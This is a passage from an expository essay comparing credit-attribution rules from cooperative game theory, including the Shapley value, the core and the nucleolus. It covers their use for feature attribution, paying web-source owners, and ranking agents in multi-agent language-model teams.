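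Time order doesn't suit the words of a prompt well, because the model has the whole prompt before it answers. Moving a fact from before the question to after it could change the fact's credit even if the answer stayed the same. Agents that work in parallel have no single order, but we can average their credit over all the orders consistent with what happened.

### Two families that keep the total

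Il Idrissi and colleagues describe two families of rules that always satisfy efficiency. The Weber set contains every rule that averages over orderings with some set of probabilities, which includes the Owen value and asymmetric Shapley values. The Harsanyi set contains every rule that divides each coalition's dividend among its members in some proportion:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T\ni i}\lambda_i(T)\,d(T), \qquad \lambda_i(T)\ge 0, \quad \sum_{i\in T}\lambda_i(T) = 1.$$

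The Shapley value divides the dividend of each coalition $T$ equally among its members, setting $\lambda_i(T)$ to $1/|T|$. In a single ordering, the dividend of $T$ goes to whichever member of $T$ enters last, so every rule based on orderings is also a way of dividing dividends.

A rule can satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom without being an asymmetric Shapley value. Suppose a rule gives the joint dividend of players 1 and 2 to player 1, that of 2 and 3 to player 2, and that of 1 and 3 to player 3. This rule satisfies all three axioms, but no set of orderings can produce it, because 1 would always have to enter after 2, 2 after 3, and 3 after 1. Frye and colleagues state that asymmetric Shapley values are the only rules that satisfy the three axioms, but this is true only under a further condition.

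If the proportions depend on the game itself, the rule also gives up additivity. One example in Il Idrissi and colleagues' paper is proportional marginal effects, which for two players splits the total in proportion to their leave-one-out scores. Suppose a model adds two independent features and ignores a third, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the first. When the coalition value is the share of the output's variance that the features explain, the scores are:

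| Rule | First feature | Second feature | Unused feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Proportional marginal effects | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The proportional rule gives the unused feature no credit and still accounts for all of the variance. But if the two features are perfect copies of each other, both leave-one-out scores are 0, so the two-player formula doesn't determine a split.

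### Without additivity: the core and the nucleolus

The core consists of all divisions $x$ of the total in which no coalition gets less than it could earn alone:

$$\sum_{i\in N}x_i = v(N), \qquad \sum_{i\in S}x_i \ge v(S) \quad\text{for every coalition } S.$$

The Shapley value fails this test in the A-B-C game because it gives A and B a total of 5/6, and they could earn 1 without C. To pass, a division must give A and B at least 1, which leaves nothing for C. The same argument applied to A and C leaves nothing for B. The only division in the core therefore gives A everything, as a competitive market would.

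Many games have an empty core. In the OR game, each of two players could earn 1 alone, but there is only 1 to share. The least core then minimizes the largest shortfall of any coalition, which in the OR game gives each player 1/2. If several divisions achieve that minimum, the nucleolus picks one by minimizing the next-largest shortfall, and so on.

The nucleolus satisfies every axiom except additivity. For example, we can add the A-B-C game to a second game that is worth 1 only when all three players take part. The nucleoli of the two games add up to 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3 for A, B and C, but the nucleolus of the combined game is 1, 1/2 and 1/2.

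Delbianco and Tohmé (2026) prove in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* that the nucleolus, in a version that allows negative shares, equals the Shapley value if a game has no interactions among three or more players. For any division of the players into two camps, the Shapley value gives each camp what it could earn alone plus half of the dividends from pairs that span the two camps. Both camps therefore have the same surplus or shortfall relative to what they could earn alone, and moving credit to one would take it from the other.

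The core can still add information in such games, because it shows how much each player's share could vary. If two players earn 3 and 1 alone and 8 together, the core allows the first player any share from 3 to 7. The Shapley value gives that player 5, the middle of the range.

When interactions are larger, the rules can differ substantially. Delbianco and Tohmé calculated all 32,768 coalition values for a model that forecasts retail orders from 15 features. They defined $v$ as the share of the predictions' variance that a set of features produced. The core was empty, and for at least one feature the nucleolus differed from the Shapley value by 0.19 of the total variance. Approximations that included only pairs of features predicted coalition values well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.90, but missed the nucleolus by about 0.18.

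It's less clear why a feature's score should pass this test. Delbianco and Tohmé say that a group of features has an "objection" if it gets less than it accounts for, but features can't leave and work elsewhere. The case for the test is stronger for people and companies. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) cites evidence that the core is better than the Shapley value at predicting how people divide payments.

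*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) proposes using the least core to pay the owners of web pages that a language model uses in an answer. The paper notes that when coalitions are worth 0 or 1, the core is non-empty only if some player is indispensable, as A is. Owners of duplicate pages could therefore get nothing, like B and C, even though the answer needs one of their pages.

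Errors in $v$ are a problem here too. To adapt an example from Harris and colleagues, suppose there are 20 sources and an answer needs all of the first ten, but an evaluator wrongly believes that the other ten together would also be enough. Only 0.1% of the coalition values are wrong, yet the smallest possible shortfall rises from 0 to 1/2. The Shapley value also fails, moving half of the credit to the ten sources that contributed nothing.

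### How often does the choice of rule matter?

Changing the rule doesn't stop effects from cancelling. In the exclusive-or game, any rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry gives both players 0, and so does the Banzhaf value. In *Dimensions of Power*, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) compare leave-one-out with the Shapley, Banzhaf and Owen values, and find that only leave-one-out always has the same sign as the effect of removing the player from the full set. The other three are guaranteed to have the same sign if adding a player always raises the coalition's value.

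In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared rules on teams of four to six language-model agents that planned, searched the web, wrote code or did office tasks. They tested leave-one-out, the Shapley and Owen values, and the Myerson value, which takes account of which agents can communicate. The rankings from the Shapley, Owen and Myerson values had average correlations of 0.76 to 1.0 with one another. Leave-one-out had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.82 with the Shapley value and used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens.

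The exception was a team for office tasks in which two agents had the same role. Leave-one-out gave most agents scores near zero, and its correlation with the Shapley value fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. Agreement was highest when one agent was indispensable, which makes the agents easy to rank.

The choice of coalition value mattered more than the choice of rule. Lu and colleagues used agents' scores to decide whose prompt to improve. The team's success rate was 48.0% with leave-one-out and 49.1% with the Shapley value when the scores measured the effect of a better prompt, but 44.2% when Shapley values measured the effect of removing an agent. In a medical team, the ranking of agents nearly reversed when the researchers measured ethical reasoning instead of diagnostic accuracy.

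### The case for keeping all four axioms

B's score in the first table ranges from 0 to 1, depending on the rule. If B were a protected trait, a company that chose the rule after seeing the coalition values could report either that the trait didn't matter or that it explained everything. A fixed rule prevents this, which is probably the best practical argument for the Shapley value. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that the lack of a unique set of weights may be a drawback of semivalues.

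One can also argue for choosing the Shapley value as the fixed rule. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that equal probabilities for all orderings have the maximum entropy, so they assume the least about the order. But equal probabilities for all coalitions, as in the Banzhaf value, sound just as neutral, so this argument favors the Shapley value only if one already wants to average over orderings.

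Fixing the rule also wouldn't stop a company from choosing the players, baseline or scale that suits it. Experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest that these choices can matter more than the choice of rule.

If the company has a good reason to use another rule, an auditor can require it to specify the weights, groups or order before calculating any coalition values. The company can then publish the ordinary Shapley values alongside its preferred scores. For a small game, this requires no extra model runs, because all the rules in the first table use the same eight coalition values.
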